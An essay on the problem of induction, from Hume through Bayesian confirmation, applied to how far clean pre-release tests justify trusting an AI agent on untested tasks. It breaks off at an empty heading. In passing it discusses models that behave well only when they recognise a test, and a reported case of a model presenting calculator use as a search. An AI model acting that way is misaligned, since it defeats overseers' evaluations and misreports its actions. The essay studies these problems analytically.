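# Theories of induction and how far a trained AI model can be trusted in untested situations

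## Trusting a trained model where it has not been tested

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Someone who has often eaten a certain kind of bread, and found it nourishing each time, expects the next loaf to be nourishing too. The example is David Hume's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* still uses it to introduce the subject. The inference is inductive because its conclusion can be false even when its premises are true, as it would be if the next loaf were poisonous.

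In a valid deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is a human, then Socrates must be mortal. LibreTexts' *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* explains that this guarantee comes from the argument's form, so any argument with the same form is valid whatever its subject. The form of an inductive argument gives no such guarantee. Suppose we infer that a woman who has been under 40 on every birthday so far will still be under 40 on her next one. This inference has the same form as the one about bread, yet she may well be turning 40. Philosophers dispute how to distinguish the two kinds of argument, and Shanahan (2022), in *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, reviews a range of proposals and finds problems with each. The dispute hardly matters for tests of AI models, since no finite set of test results entails what a model will do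 with an untested input.

Machine learning, the branch of computing behind most present-day AI, involves induction in two places. The first is training, when a program extracts general patterns from examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as automated induction and warns that its practical success has not eliminated the philosophical problem. The second is testing, when a developer sees the trained model behave well and concludes that it will behave well in use. Philosophers and statisticians were studying how much confidence this kind of conclusion deserves long before machine learning existed.

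### Training and test sets

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from being fitted to data, rather than from instructions written out by programmers. The usual method is deep learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, data in such a model pass through layers of interconnected units, and each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Developers of general-purpose models first train them this way on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound (pre-training). They then refine the models for particular uses, for instance by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones (post-training). Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and the inner workings of these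 models remain poorly understood. Developers therefore cannot look up in the code what a model will do in some situation, and mostly have to test it.

Success on the training examples proves little about how a model will perform on other cases. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) imagine an experimenter who measures the force needed to pull objects of different weights over a rough surface. A straight line passes close to the measured points, while a complicated curve passes through all of them and so has zero training error. The line and the curve give different forces for the weights in between, and the measurements alone are not enough to tell which is more accurate there.

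Practitioners therefore fit the model to one part of their data, the training set, and count its errors on another, the test set, which played no part in the fitting. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) treats this split as the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. The split became standard practice in the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts how the US defence research agency DARPA began to judge projects by their performance on held-out data after years of unfulfilled promises from the AI researchers it funded.

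A model's error rate on a test set estimates its error rate on new cases. For the estimate to be sound, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be separate draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them. Independence is easy to lose. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, and if they reuse the same test cases in every round, they are in effect fitting the model to the test. Sometimes the test questions are also in the training data.

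### Distributions and distribution shift

A distribution is the set of probabilities of different situations or inputs. For a coding assistant, it would cover how often users ask for a bug fix or a new feature, in which programming languages, and with what files attached. Cases are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when each is a separate draw from the same distribution. The textbook example is drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back before drawing again.

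Whether real data resemble draws from an urn, as the i.i.d. assumption requires, depends on how people collected them. von Luxburg and Schölkopf accept the assumption for a large collection of handwritten digits by many writers but reject it for drug discovery. Laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists test only a few carefully chosen compounds, and the results are no guide to compounds in general. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the assumption as plausible for language models when every task starts in a new chat session that carries nothing over from earlier ones. The assumption fails for agents (models that act over many steps using tools) when what happened in one task affects the next.

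The standard theory also assumes that the distribution is fixed, but in practice it can change. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution on which a developer trained or tested a model and the one on which people use it. If only the proportions of different kinds of input change, the test record still contains some examples of each kind, but it contains no examples of a wholly new kind. Ordinary test sets do not measure how a model handles distribution shift, because they come from the same source as the training data and often contain very similar examples. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues for a stricter design that excludes any test example too similar to a training example, on the grounds that people expect generative models to respond well to totally novel inputs.

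### A worked case

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent and has a pool of past user requests, with a clear description of what the pool contains. The developer draws 3,000 tasks from the pool at random, runs each in a fresh session, checks the agent's actions for harm, such as deleting a customer's database or leaking a password, and finds none. Assume the checks miss nothing and the 3,000 tasks were not used in training.

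The developer is about to release the agent, which will receive 10 million tasks. Nine million will be like those in the pool. The other million will be of a kind the pool lacked, perhaps because they involve a tool that did not exist when the pool's requests came in.

These numbers are close to those in practice. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed language models process billions a day, so 10 million tasks is if anything modest. Random draws from a stated pool are also used in practice. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a procedure that takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the older model's reply, and has the new model write another.

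The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a pool of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used this way. The pool excluded business customers, developers' use of the models through the API, the coding product Codex and every conversation with an attached file. Even with a pool of that size, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages.

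### Three claims that a clean record might support

People who have seen such a record tend to call the agent safe. The word can stand for at least three claims, each bolder than the one before:

- (A) The agent's failure rate on fresh tasks from the same pool is low.
- (B) Its failure rate is low on tasks from a different distribution.
- (C) The agent will not fail in any situation, including situations that it can tell apart from tests.

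Test sets exist to support Claim A. The worked case is stipulated to meet the first two of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, and the number of tests determines how low a failure rate the developer may infer. But even a very low rate produces failures when the agent performs enough tasks. If it fails on one in a million tasks of the familiar kinds, 3,000 tests will almost certainly reveal no failures, while nine million tasks will produce about nine.

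Jones and colleagues distinguish this effect of scale from distribution shift, and find it even within a single query. A model that refuses a request nearly every time can still give a harmful answer if someone repeats the request often enough. They measured the probability of a bad answer to each query, whereas an ordinary test records only whether one appeared. They used these probabilities to extrapolate from 900 queries to 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Testers can therefore sometimes recover information relevant to claim A that a count of passes and failures leaves out.

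Developers can often fix, or at least plan for, the kinds of failure that testing has revealed, so the kinds it has not yet revealed are more troubling. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) compares the developer to a naturalist estimating the chance that the next animal will belong to a species not yet seen. It proves that under i.i.d. sampling, the chance of meeting a new kind of failure on the next task never rises as testing goes on, and eventually falls towards zero. How soon it falls depends on the distribution, which the developer does not know, so no number of tests fixed in advance is enough for every system. The developer has to judge from the results whether more are needed.

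The test record alone cannot support Claim B. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that inferring anything from a score beyond the expected error on the same distribution requires further assumptions, and that whoever makes the inference should state those assumptions and give evidence for them. This can be manageable when the tester knows how the test distribution differs from the one expected in use, and Li and colleagues extend their method to tasks drawn from such a different distribution. The million new tasks in the worked case are harder to handle because they involve something absent from all 3,000 results, and reweighting those results cannot supply an example of it. Confidence about the new tasks therefore has to come from a reason to think that the agent will treat them like the old ones.

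The OpenAI study offers some evidence on how much shift matters in practice. Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave in 20 different ways, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Their worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. They trace most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the live one. Changes in what users asked for mattered less. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

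That is encouraging for claim B where the shift is small, as it probably was between successive versions of one chat product, but it is weak evidence about a new kind of task. OpenAI warns that past traffic may not match what users do after a major product change or the release of a new tool. The calculator case shows that two distributions can differ even when users make the same requests, because a model responds to its tools and surroundings as well as to its users.

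Claim C implies both of the others, and one failure anywhere refutes it. It covers situations that a random sample would be very unlikely to include, such as a request that an attacker finds after a long search. It also rules out a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. This is a current concern because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

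### Two questions about induction

Discussions of such claims often treat two questions as one. The first is why induction works at all, that is, what reason we have in any field to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. The second is whether particular observations justify a particular conclusion, assuming that induction works in general.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson held in 1952 that it makes sense to ask whether a particular inductive belief is reasonable, but not whether induction as a whole is. He compared this to the law. A person can check whether an act is legal by consulting the law of the land, but there is no further law for judging whether the law of the land is legal. Similarly, Strawson thought, calling a belief reasonable just means that there is good inductive evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the main objection, which is that conforming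 to accepted standards does not show that a conclusion is likely to be true.

Whoever is right about that, the developer in the worked case should separate the general question of whether induction is justified from whether the test results support trusting this agent on new tasks. Doubt about induction in general applies equally to claims A, B and C and to the belief that bread is safe to eat, so it is no reason to hold back this agent in particular. A general defence of induction would not help either, because it would leave open whether 3,000 tasks from the pool are good evidence about a million tasks of another kind. Strawson's standard is more informative here. He holds that evidence for a generalisation is strong in proportion to the number of favourable instances and the variety of circumstances in which people have found them. The developer has many favourable instances, but none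 from the new circumstances.

Four accounts of induction bear on one or both questions. Humean sceptics argue that neither logic nor experience can establish, without circularity, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Bayesians treat induction as revising degrees of belief according to how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. Falsificationists, following Karl Popper, deny that science rests on induction and credit a hypothesis only with having survived serious attempts to refute it. Statistical learning theory, which originated in Russia in the 1960s, provides proven limits on how far a model's error on new cases is likely to exceed its error on observed ones, provided that both sets of cases come from the same distribution. Two further arguments raise problems for all four accounts. In Nelson Goodman's riddle, the same observations support incompatible predictions depending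 on the words used to describe them. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learning method beats random guessing on average if every logically possible future counts equally.

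## Hume's argument and the replies to it, from 1739

David Hume first published his argument about induction in 1739, in a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* called *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*. A shorter version followed in 1748 in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. In both he asked how people come to believe things they neither perceive nor remember, and answered that they rely on cause and effect. For example, someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people were once there, because people make watches.

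Hume argued that nobody can discover an object's causes and effects just by inspecting it. Adam, on first seeing water, could not have worked out from its fluidity and transparency that it would suffocate him. People learn that flame brings heat by always finding the two together. That experience covers only the flames they have met, but they expect heat from the next flame too. Hume asked how they get from past experience to that expectation.

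### The dilemma

Hume argued that if reasoning leads people from observed cases to conclusions about unobserved ones, it must rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers now call this the Uniformity Principle. Hume looked for a way to establish it, and recognised only two kinds of argument. Demonstrative arguments prove things that nobody can deny without contradiction, such as that three times five is half of thirty. Probable arguments concern matters of fact and draw on experience.

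A demonstrative argument cannot establish the principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. We can conceive of this clearly, so no demonstration rules it out.

A probable argument cannot establish the principle either. Whenever we argue from experience, we assume that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Anyone who argues from experience that nature is uniform therefore assumes what they are trying to prove, which Hume called going in a circle.

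Hume argues that we can't justify expecting heat from the next flame by saying that flames have a hidden power to produce it. Even if past flames had such a power, we perceive only the outward qualities of the next flame, and need some reason to think that the same power accompanies them. If the reason is that powers and outward qualities have gone together in the past, we face the original question again, however often we give that answer.

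Some critics reply that Hume was wrong to look for a single principle behind all inductions. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), by Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, discusses Elliott Sober's charge that Hume committed a quantifier-shift fallacy. Every induction may rest on some assumption without all of them resting on the same one, just as every book has an author although no one person wrote them all. If Sober is right, justifying induction need not be circular, but each assumption still needs support from another induction, which has assumptions of its own. Sober thinks this endless regress leaves Hume's conclusion largely intact. Samir Okasha suggests that a regress may be less bad than a circle, and John Norton, who holds that local facts support each induction, thinks the regress ends harmlessly.

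Other critics attack the first half of the dilemma. Kant argued that having any experience at all requires some knowledge of the world, including the concept of causation. Others have looked for a proof that inductive conclusions are probable, and Bayesian confirmation theory grew out of that project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes how David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster reply by appealing to explanation. If a coin keeps landing heads, bias becomes a better explanation than chance, and a biased coin will go on landing heads. Similarly, they argue, the best explanation of a natural regularity is a law that also covers unobserved cases.

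But a law restricted to the times and places observed so far would explain the observations equally well. Foster answers that a restricted law would be more mysterious than a universal one. That may be true of laws of nature, but it is hard to apply to the agent in the worked case. An agent that avoids harm only on some kinds of task would not be mysterious, since its training covered only some kinds.

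### Custom

Hume gave his own account of induction in the next part of the *Enquiry*, *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*. People who have often found flame and heat together come to expect heat from flame by custom, or habit. The expectation is a natural instinct that no reasoning can produce or prevent. A child who has burnt a hand on a candle will avoid candles without having followed any argument about the uniformity of nature.

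Hume thought custom also explained why a thousand instances persuade us when a single one does not. If induction came from reason, he argued, one instance ought to be enough, just as reason can learn from one circle everything it would learn from all the circles in the universe. A statistician would object that 3,000 random draws tell us more than one, but this is true only if the draws come independently from the same distribution, which is itself an assumption about a matter of fact.

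Scholars disagree about what Hume meant to conclude. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, he first establishes that no chain of reasoning leads from observed cases to the next one. Concluding that the inference is unjustified requires a further premise. Don Garrett and David Owen believe that Hume never drew that conclusion and was making a psychological claim, that inductive beliefs do not come from reasoning. Tom Beauchamp and Alexander Rosenberg read him as attacking the rationalist view that some inductive arguments are demonstrative, but this reading leaves it unclear why he also argued against probable arguments.

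Some evidence in Hume's writing supports a limited reading of his conclusion. He thought custom less prone to error than reasoning, and the *Treatise* contains rules for judging causes and effects. Most readers have nevertheless taken him for a sceptic about justification, and the replies below respond to that reading. His psychological claim also matters to the developer, because someone who has watched 3,000 clean runs will come to expect another, whether or not the tests were varied enough to warrant it.

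### Running the argument on the tested agent

Suppose an AI agent has done nothing harmful in 3,000 tests. Its developer cannot deductively prove from this that it will behave well on the next task, because it is conceivable that the agent will delete a customer's database on task 3,001. The developer may appeal to experience instead. For example, it may have released 20 earlier agents after the same kind of tests, all of which have behaved well since. This is relevant evidence, but inferring from those 20 agents how the next one will behave is another induction, and so is any argument that such track records are a good guide. The record can therefore add to the confidence of someone who already trusts induction, but it cannot be the ultimate justification for that trust.

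Better methodology does not remove the difficulty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) applies Hume's argument to formal methods in general, and points out that a procedure for deciding whether a method is adequate is itself a method whose adequacy can be questioned. A developer who uses a second set of tests to check the first will have to ask whether the second set is adequate.

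All this applies equally to a bridge that has passed a load test, a medicine that has done well in trials, and the sunrise. Hume remarked that we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow. The cases can differ in the assumption each inference needs and in how much experience supports it. Engineers assume that steel will go on behaving as it has in many structures and laboratory tests, under loads that vary in a few well-understood ways. An AI agent's developer assumes that the agent will treat a new kind of task as it treated the old ones. Tasks can differ in indefinitely many ways, and no comparably well-tested theory connects a model's weights to its behavior. A Humean can accept this comparison, since it takes the ordinary standards of induction for granted and measures each case against them.

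Hume's remarks about bread apply fairly well to learned models. He wrote that we see the colour and texture of a loaf but not the qualities that make it nourishing, and that these might change while its appearance stayed the same. Similarly, a developer sees what a model does but mostly cannot see what makes it do so. Unlike someone eating bread, who gets a new loaf each time, the developer can copy the model's weights exactly and release the same model it tested. But the developer still cannot tell from an exact copy how the model will respond to a kind of input that nobody has tried.

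### Externalists and the harmless circle

Some philosophers accept that the justification of induction is circular but deny that this matters. James Van Cleve and David Papineau distinguish two kinds of circularity. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises. It is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable, as in "most inferences by this rule have succeeded, so most inferences by this rule succeed". The only premise is about past inferences, and a person could accept it without believing that the rule is reliable.

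Externalists about justification hold that someone who reasons from justified premises by a reliable method has a justified conclusion, even without knowing that the method is reliable. So if induction is reliable, the argument from its past success justifies believing that it is. Deduction gives this view some support because it faces a similar problem. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts that p is true and that p implies q, but will not conclude that q is true. Achilles gets it to accept another premise, that if both of these hold then q is true, and it still refuses. No argument can justify a basic rule of logic to someone who is unwilling to use it, and Marc Lange notes that we might therefore require only that a fundamental form of reasoning support its own reliability.

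But absurd rules can also support themselves. A counterinductivist, who expects the opposite of whatever has happened so far, can infer from the method's record of failure that it will do well from now on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau concedes that his argument will not persuade a counterinductivist or a sceptic. He regards it as a check that our beliefs about induction are consistent with one another, which is useful but falls well short of answering Hume.

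Externalists reply that a developer's trust in an agent is justified if the developer's way of judging agents is reliable. Two developers might have equally clean records, though only one uses tests that reliably pick out agents that are safe on new kinds of task. The externalist may say that only this developer is justified in believing claim B. But neither developer can tell from its record whether its tests are the reliable ones, which both would like to know before release.

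### Reichenbach's wager

Hans Reichenbach agreed with Hume that nobody can show that induction will succeed. In 1938 he defended it on the weaker, pragmatic ground that it will succeed if any method does. He compared a person who relies on induction to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could.

Reichenbach held that induction aims to find the limit towards which the frequency of an event converges as observations continue. His method, the straight rule, is to posit that the limit is close to the frequency observed so far. If an AI agent passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the rule gives a failure rate of zero. If the agent then fails about once in every million tasks, the rule's estimates will eventually approach one in a million and stay close to it. If the frequency never settles, there is no limit for any method to find. Reichenbach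 argued that we therefore lose nothing by using induction, whether or not a limit exists.

This argument has several weak points. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg considers the most destructive to be that a method can predict well even when the proportion of successes has no limit. For example, a machine might produce one success, then two failures, four successes, eight failures and so on, doubling each time. The overall proportion of successes would swing forever between roughly one third and two thirds, but anyone who had spotted the pattern could predict every result.

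Many other rules also converge to the limit when there is one. For example, a rule could set the agent's estimated failure rate at 50% until the agent has completed 10 million tasks, and only then switch to the observed frequency. This rule is as certain to converge as the straight rule, but it would have been useless throughout the deployment that the developer has to decide about. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because it is simple and because he thought it carried the smallest risk, but its guarantee of eventual convergence is no reason to trust its early estimates over those of other convergent rules.

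Reichenbach illustrates his argument with a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. He advises the man to cast his net, since otherwise he is certain to catch nothing. Lange objects that this also assumes the man loses nothing by trying. The developer can hold back its agent, and releasing an agent that does harm may be much worse than not releasing it.

### Schurz's meta-induction

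Reichenbach answered the suggestion that a clairvoyant might predict better than induction. He argued that we could tell whether the clairvoyant was reliable only by checking past predictions, which is itself induction. Gerhard Schurz developed this idea into a more exact theory. He distinguishes object-induction, which projects patterns in events, from meta-induction, which relies on the past success of methods for predicting those events.

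Schurz's proofs concern a repeated prediction game. In a simple version, each method in a pool forecasts a number between 0 and 1, the outcome is then 0 or 1, and the method's loss is the distance between its forecast and the outcome. The meta-inductivist sees the other forecasts before making one. Copying the method with the lowest total loss so far can go very badly, because each leading method may start to forecast badly just as the meta-inductivist adopts it. Schurz therefore has the meta-inductivist forecast a weighted average of the other methods' forecasts. Each method's weight is the amount by which its total loss so far is lower than the meta-inductivist's, or zero if it isn't lower.

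Suppose one method has a lead of 3 and forecasts 0.9, a second has a lead of 1 and forecasts 0.5, and the rest have no lead. The meta-inductivist forecasts (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.8.

Seen from the other side, these leads are the meta-inductivist's regret, the extra loss from not having followed a given method from the start. Sterkenburg states the bound that these weights guarantee. With K methods in the pool, after n rounds:

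meta-inductivist's average loss ≤ best method's average loss + √(K/n)

The bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, so it does not depend on the Uniformity Principle. With four methods, √(K/n) is 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. If the best method has an average loss of 0.05 over 10,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist's average loss will be at most 0.07. Other ways of calculating the weights give a bound that grows with the logarithm of K, which helps most when the pool is large. For 1,000 methods and 10,000 rounds, the margin falls from about 0.32 to about 0.06.

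The meta-inductivist can do nearly as well as the best available method and still do badly. If the best of the four methods has an average loss of 0.48 after 10,000 rounds, the bound allows the meta-inductivist an average loss of 0.50, which anyone can achieve by forecasting 0.5 every time. The theorem does not guarantee that the pool contains a good method, or even that a good method exists.

Schurz moves from meta-induction to ordinary induction (object-induction) by adding the empirical premise that ordinary induction has so far predicted better than rivals such as clairvoyance. He concludes that the meta-inductivist should favour it. He argues that this is not circular, because a mathematical proof supports meta-induction and he uses past experience only in the later step to ordinary induction.

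Sterkenburg thinks the argument comes close to justifying induction but needs a stronger premise than Schurz's. Object-induction must be so far ahead that the weighted average almost matches its forecasts. Even then, the argument supports following object-induction only for now, since another method might overtake it. Another question is whether the guarantee must still hold when people keep adding methods to the pool. Schurz responded in 2021 by analyzing the case of unboundedly many methods.

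Philosophers still dispute the empirical step. In *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, Bakshi (2025) raises problems of identification and indetermination against the claim that meta-induction selects object-induction in our world. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2023) attributes the performance of Schurz's algorithms to statistical correlations among the errors of different prediction methods, and does not accept that the algorithms solve Hume's problem.

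Even if Schurz is right, his theorem is of little help to the developer. Suppose the developer has four methods for forecasting whether the agent will do harm on each task. After four rounds, √(K/n) equals 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound rules out no outcome. A long record on familiar tasks would reduce the margin, but the bound concerns average loss over all rounds, and the method that did best on familiar tasks may do badly on new ones.

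Averages can also hide rare failures. If the agent does harm on nine of the nine million familiar tasks, a method that always forecasts "no harm" misses all nine, yet its average loss is only one in a million, which would be very hard to beat.

### What a Humean may say of claims A, B and C

Hume did not want to do without induction, unlike Popper, who accepted Hume's conclusion. Hume answered the objection that his own conduct refuted his doubts by saying that he was quite satisfied as an agent, but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of the inference. A Humean can therefore judge some inductions better than others while denying that reason gives any of them a foundation.

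Claim A, that the failure rate is low on fresh tasks from the same pool, needs comparatively modest assumptions. The agent and its surroundings must stay the same, and the same random process must keep drawing tasks from the pool. Hume's argument applies to these assumptions, as it does to any other about the future, but we make similar ones whenever we trust a thermometer. A Humean can accept claim A as readily as a thermometer reading, as long as the claimed failure rate is one that 3,000 tests can support.

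Claim B also depends on the assumption that the million new tasks resemble the old ones in whatever respects keep the agent from doing harm. Custom may lead the developer to expect this because the tasks look alike. Hume observed that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same, because experience has taught us how far to trust their appearance. The developer lacks such experience with the new tasks, but could get some by trying the agent on a few of them or by looking at how earlier agents behaved when first given an unfamiliar tool. A Humean would believe claim B only to the degree that such evidence supported it.

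Claim C is about every situation, so no finite record could establish it, even if nature were known to be uniform in most respects. A Humean would say the same of the claim that all bread is nourishing. There is also a more specific reason to doubt Claim C. If some cue shows the agent that it is being tested, that cue was present in all 3,000 observed cases and will be missing in use, so the developer has never seen what the agent does without it.

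## Bayesian confirmation, from 1763

Hume asked what reason people have to expect anything of unobserved cases. Thomas Bayes, an English minister, worked on the related question of how strong the expectation should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he may have been responding directly to Hume's *Enquiry*. After Bayes died, his friend Richard Price found the work among his papers and sent it to the Royal Society in 1763 as *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*. Mathematicians could already calculate how often an event of known probability was likely to happen in a given number of trials. Bayes worked in reverse, starting from the number of times an event had happened and failed to happen, and looked for the chance that its unknown probability lay between any two limits. Price wrote that people know by common sense that more experiments give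 more reason for a conclusion, but not how much more.

### Bayes' theorem and likelihood ratios

Bayesians represent the strength of a belief by a number from 0 to 1. A person's prior is their degree of belief in a hypothesis before they take some evidence into account, and their posterior is their degree of belief afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

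Here P(H) is the prior, P(H | E) is the posterior, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the average probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, and surprising evidence raises it more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of the 1919 eclipse, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the Sun bending light as Einstein had predicted. The result surprised physicists, meaning P(E) was low, so it greatly strengthened the case for general relativity.

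When we compare two hypotheses, P(E) cancels out:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the developer in the worked case thinks its agent does harm on either one task in a thousand or one in a million. The probability of 3,000 clean tests is about 0.05 at the higher rate and 0.997 at the lower one, so the results multiply the odds on the lower rate by about 20. A developer that began with even odds should now be about 95% sure of the lower rate.

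An agent that never does harm is certain to pass all 3,000 tests, and so is an agent that does harm only outside tests. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is therefore 1, so passing the tests leaves their relative odds unchanged.

One argument for keeping degrees of belief consistent with the probability rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who is 75% confident that it will rain and 30% confident that it won't should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains, and $30 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. Buying both means spending $105 to receive $100, whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

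But people can follow all these rules and still not learn from experience. Someone who has seen a hundred black ravens and no others can become less confident that the next will be black without breaking the rules, if their prior was unusual enough. Subjective Bayesians allow any consistent prior. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be unbiased, and the usual candidate is a uniform one.

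### The rule of succession

Let θ be the agent's failure rate, the probability that it does harm on any one task. A uniform prior gives equal probability to ranges of equal width, so θ is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.8 and 0.9. If tasks are independent, n of them will all be clean with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of θ gives the overall probability of n clean tasks:

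∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1)

Bayes described a table that makes the result easy to see. Someone throws a ball onto it at random and draws a line through the place where it stops, then throws another ball n times and counts how often it stops to the left of the line. The line's position represents the unknown failure rate, and each later throw that stops to its left represents a failure. There are no failures exactly when the first throw lands furthest left. Each of the n + 1 throws is equally likely to do so, so the probability of no failures is 1/(n + 1).

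To find the probability that the next m tasks will be clean, given that the first n were, we divide the probability of n + m clean tasks by the probability of n:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m = 1, this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), a case of the rule of succession that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814. Under that rule, after s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

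For the agent, n is 3,000. If we treat all 10 million future tasks as draws from the same pool as the tests, the results are:

- The chance of failure on the next task is 1/3,002.
- The chance that the next 3,000 tasks are all clean is 3,001/6,001, or about one half.
- The chance that the next 10 million tasks are all clean is 3,001/10,003,001, or about 0.0003.

### What the data settle and what the prior settles

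A second developer with the same test results might have started with a probability of one half that the agent never fails, and spread the other half uniformly over all failure rates. An agent that never fails is certain to pass all 3,000 tests, but if the failure rate is instead drawn from the uniform distribution, the probability of passing them all is only 1/3,001. The tests therefore raise the probability that the agent never fails from 0.5 to 3,001/3,002, and the probability of 10 million tasks without a failure is about 0.9997.

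The two answers differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and only the priors were different. The table shows how this can happen.

| Failure rate | Chance of 3,000 clean tests | Chance of 10 million clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | less than one in a trillion | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.74 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.997 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.99997 | 0.90 |
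| Never | 1 | 1 |

The tests are strong evidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Even the first developer should now be 95% sure of this, and classical confidence bounds give almost the same figure. Claim A, that the failure rate is low on fresh tasks from the same pool, is therefore well supported if "low" means below one in 1,000. But a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 9,000 harmful acts in the nine million familiar tasks.

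The tests barely distinguish between the last three rows, which matter most for the release. The likelihood ratio between "never" and "one in a million" is only 1.003. If the second developer had put its half on one in a million instead of on zero, its answer would have fallen from 0.9997 to 0.00005. A developer has to choose between those priors using something other than the test results.

There is some evidence against "never" for language models. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that every model tested failed some of the time when given the same prompts repeatedly. One model was about 94.6% reliable even at the setting meant to make its outputs least random. The agent's failure rate can't plausibly be anywhere near that high, so these results are a poor guide to its actual rate, but they make a rate of exactly zero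 harder to believe. A restriction outside the model would be a better reason to believe the rate is zero. For example, an agent cannot leak a password that nobody has given it.

### The principle of indifference

Laplace justified the uniform prior by the principle of indifference, which gives hypotheses equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Bayes instead justified it on the grounds that it makes every possible number of successes in n trials equally probable before the trials begin. Price reports that Bayes first relied on a postulate that equal ranges of the unknown probability are equally likely, then worried that not everyone would find it reasonable, and moved his reasons for it into a separate note.

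The principle gives inconsistent answers because there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities. The first developer treated all failure rates as equally likely, so it began with a 90% belief that the agent would fail on more than one task in ten, which is very pessimistic for a product close to release. It could instead have treated each order of magnitude as equally likely, down to a rate of one in 100 million, so that a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 was as likely as a rate above one in ten. The same 3,000 clean tests would then have given a 0.19 chance of 10 million clean tasks, about 600 times higher than before. If it had treated all possible sequences of clean and harmful tasks as equally likely, the next task would have had an even chance of being harmful whatever the tests had shown.

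Michael Huemer has tried to rescue the principle by applying it only to the most basic possibilities, meaning those that explain the others. This may work for dice, but it is unclear what the basic possibilities are for an AI agent, whose failure rate depends on its weights, its training and the mix of tasks. The same difficulty affects arguments that use the principle to predict what goals an AI system will have.

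John Norton thinks no repair is possible. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he imagines ten simple hypotheses and a hundred complicated ones that fit the evidence equally well. If we give each group a probability of one half, every simple hypothesis starts out ten times as probable as every complicated one. If we give all 110 the same probability, the simple ones have no advantage. The probability calculus favours neither choice. Ray Solomonoff's prior, which favours hypotheses that a short computer program can generate, likewise depends on an assumption about the world. Norton argues that no calculus of induction, whether or not it uses probabilities, can start out completely neutral and still learn from evidence.

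### Exchangeability

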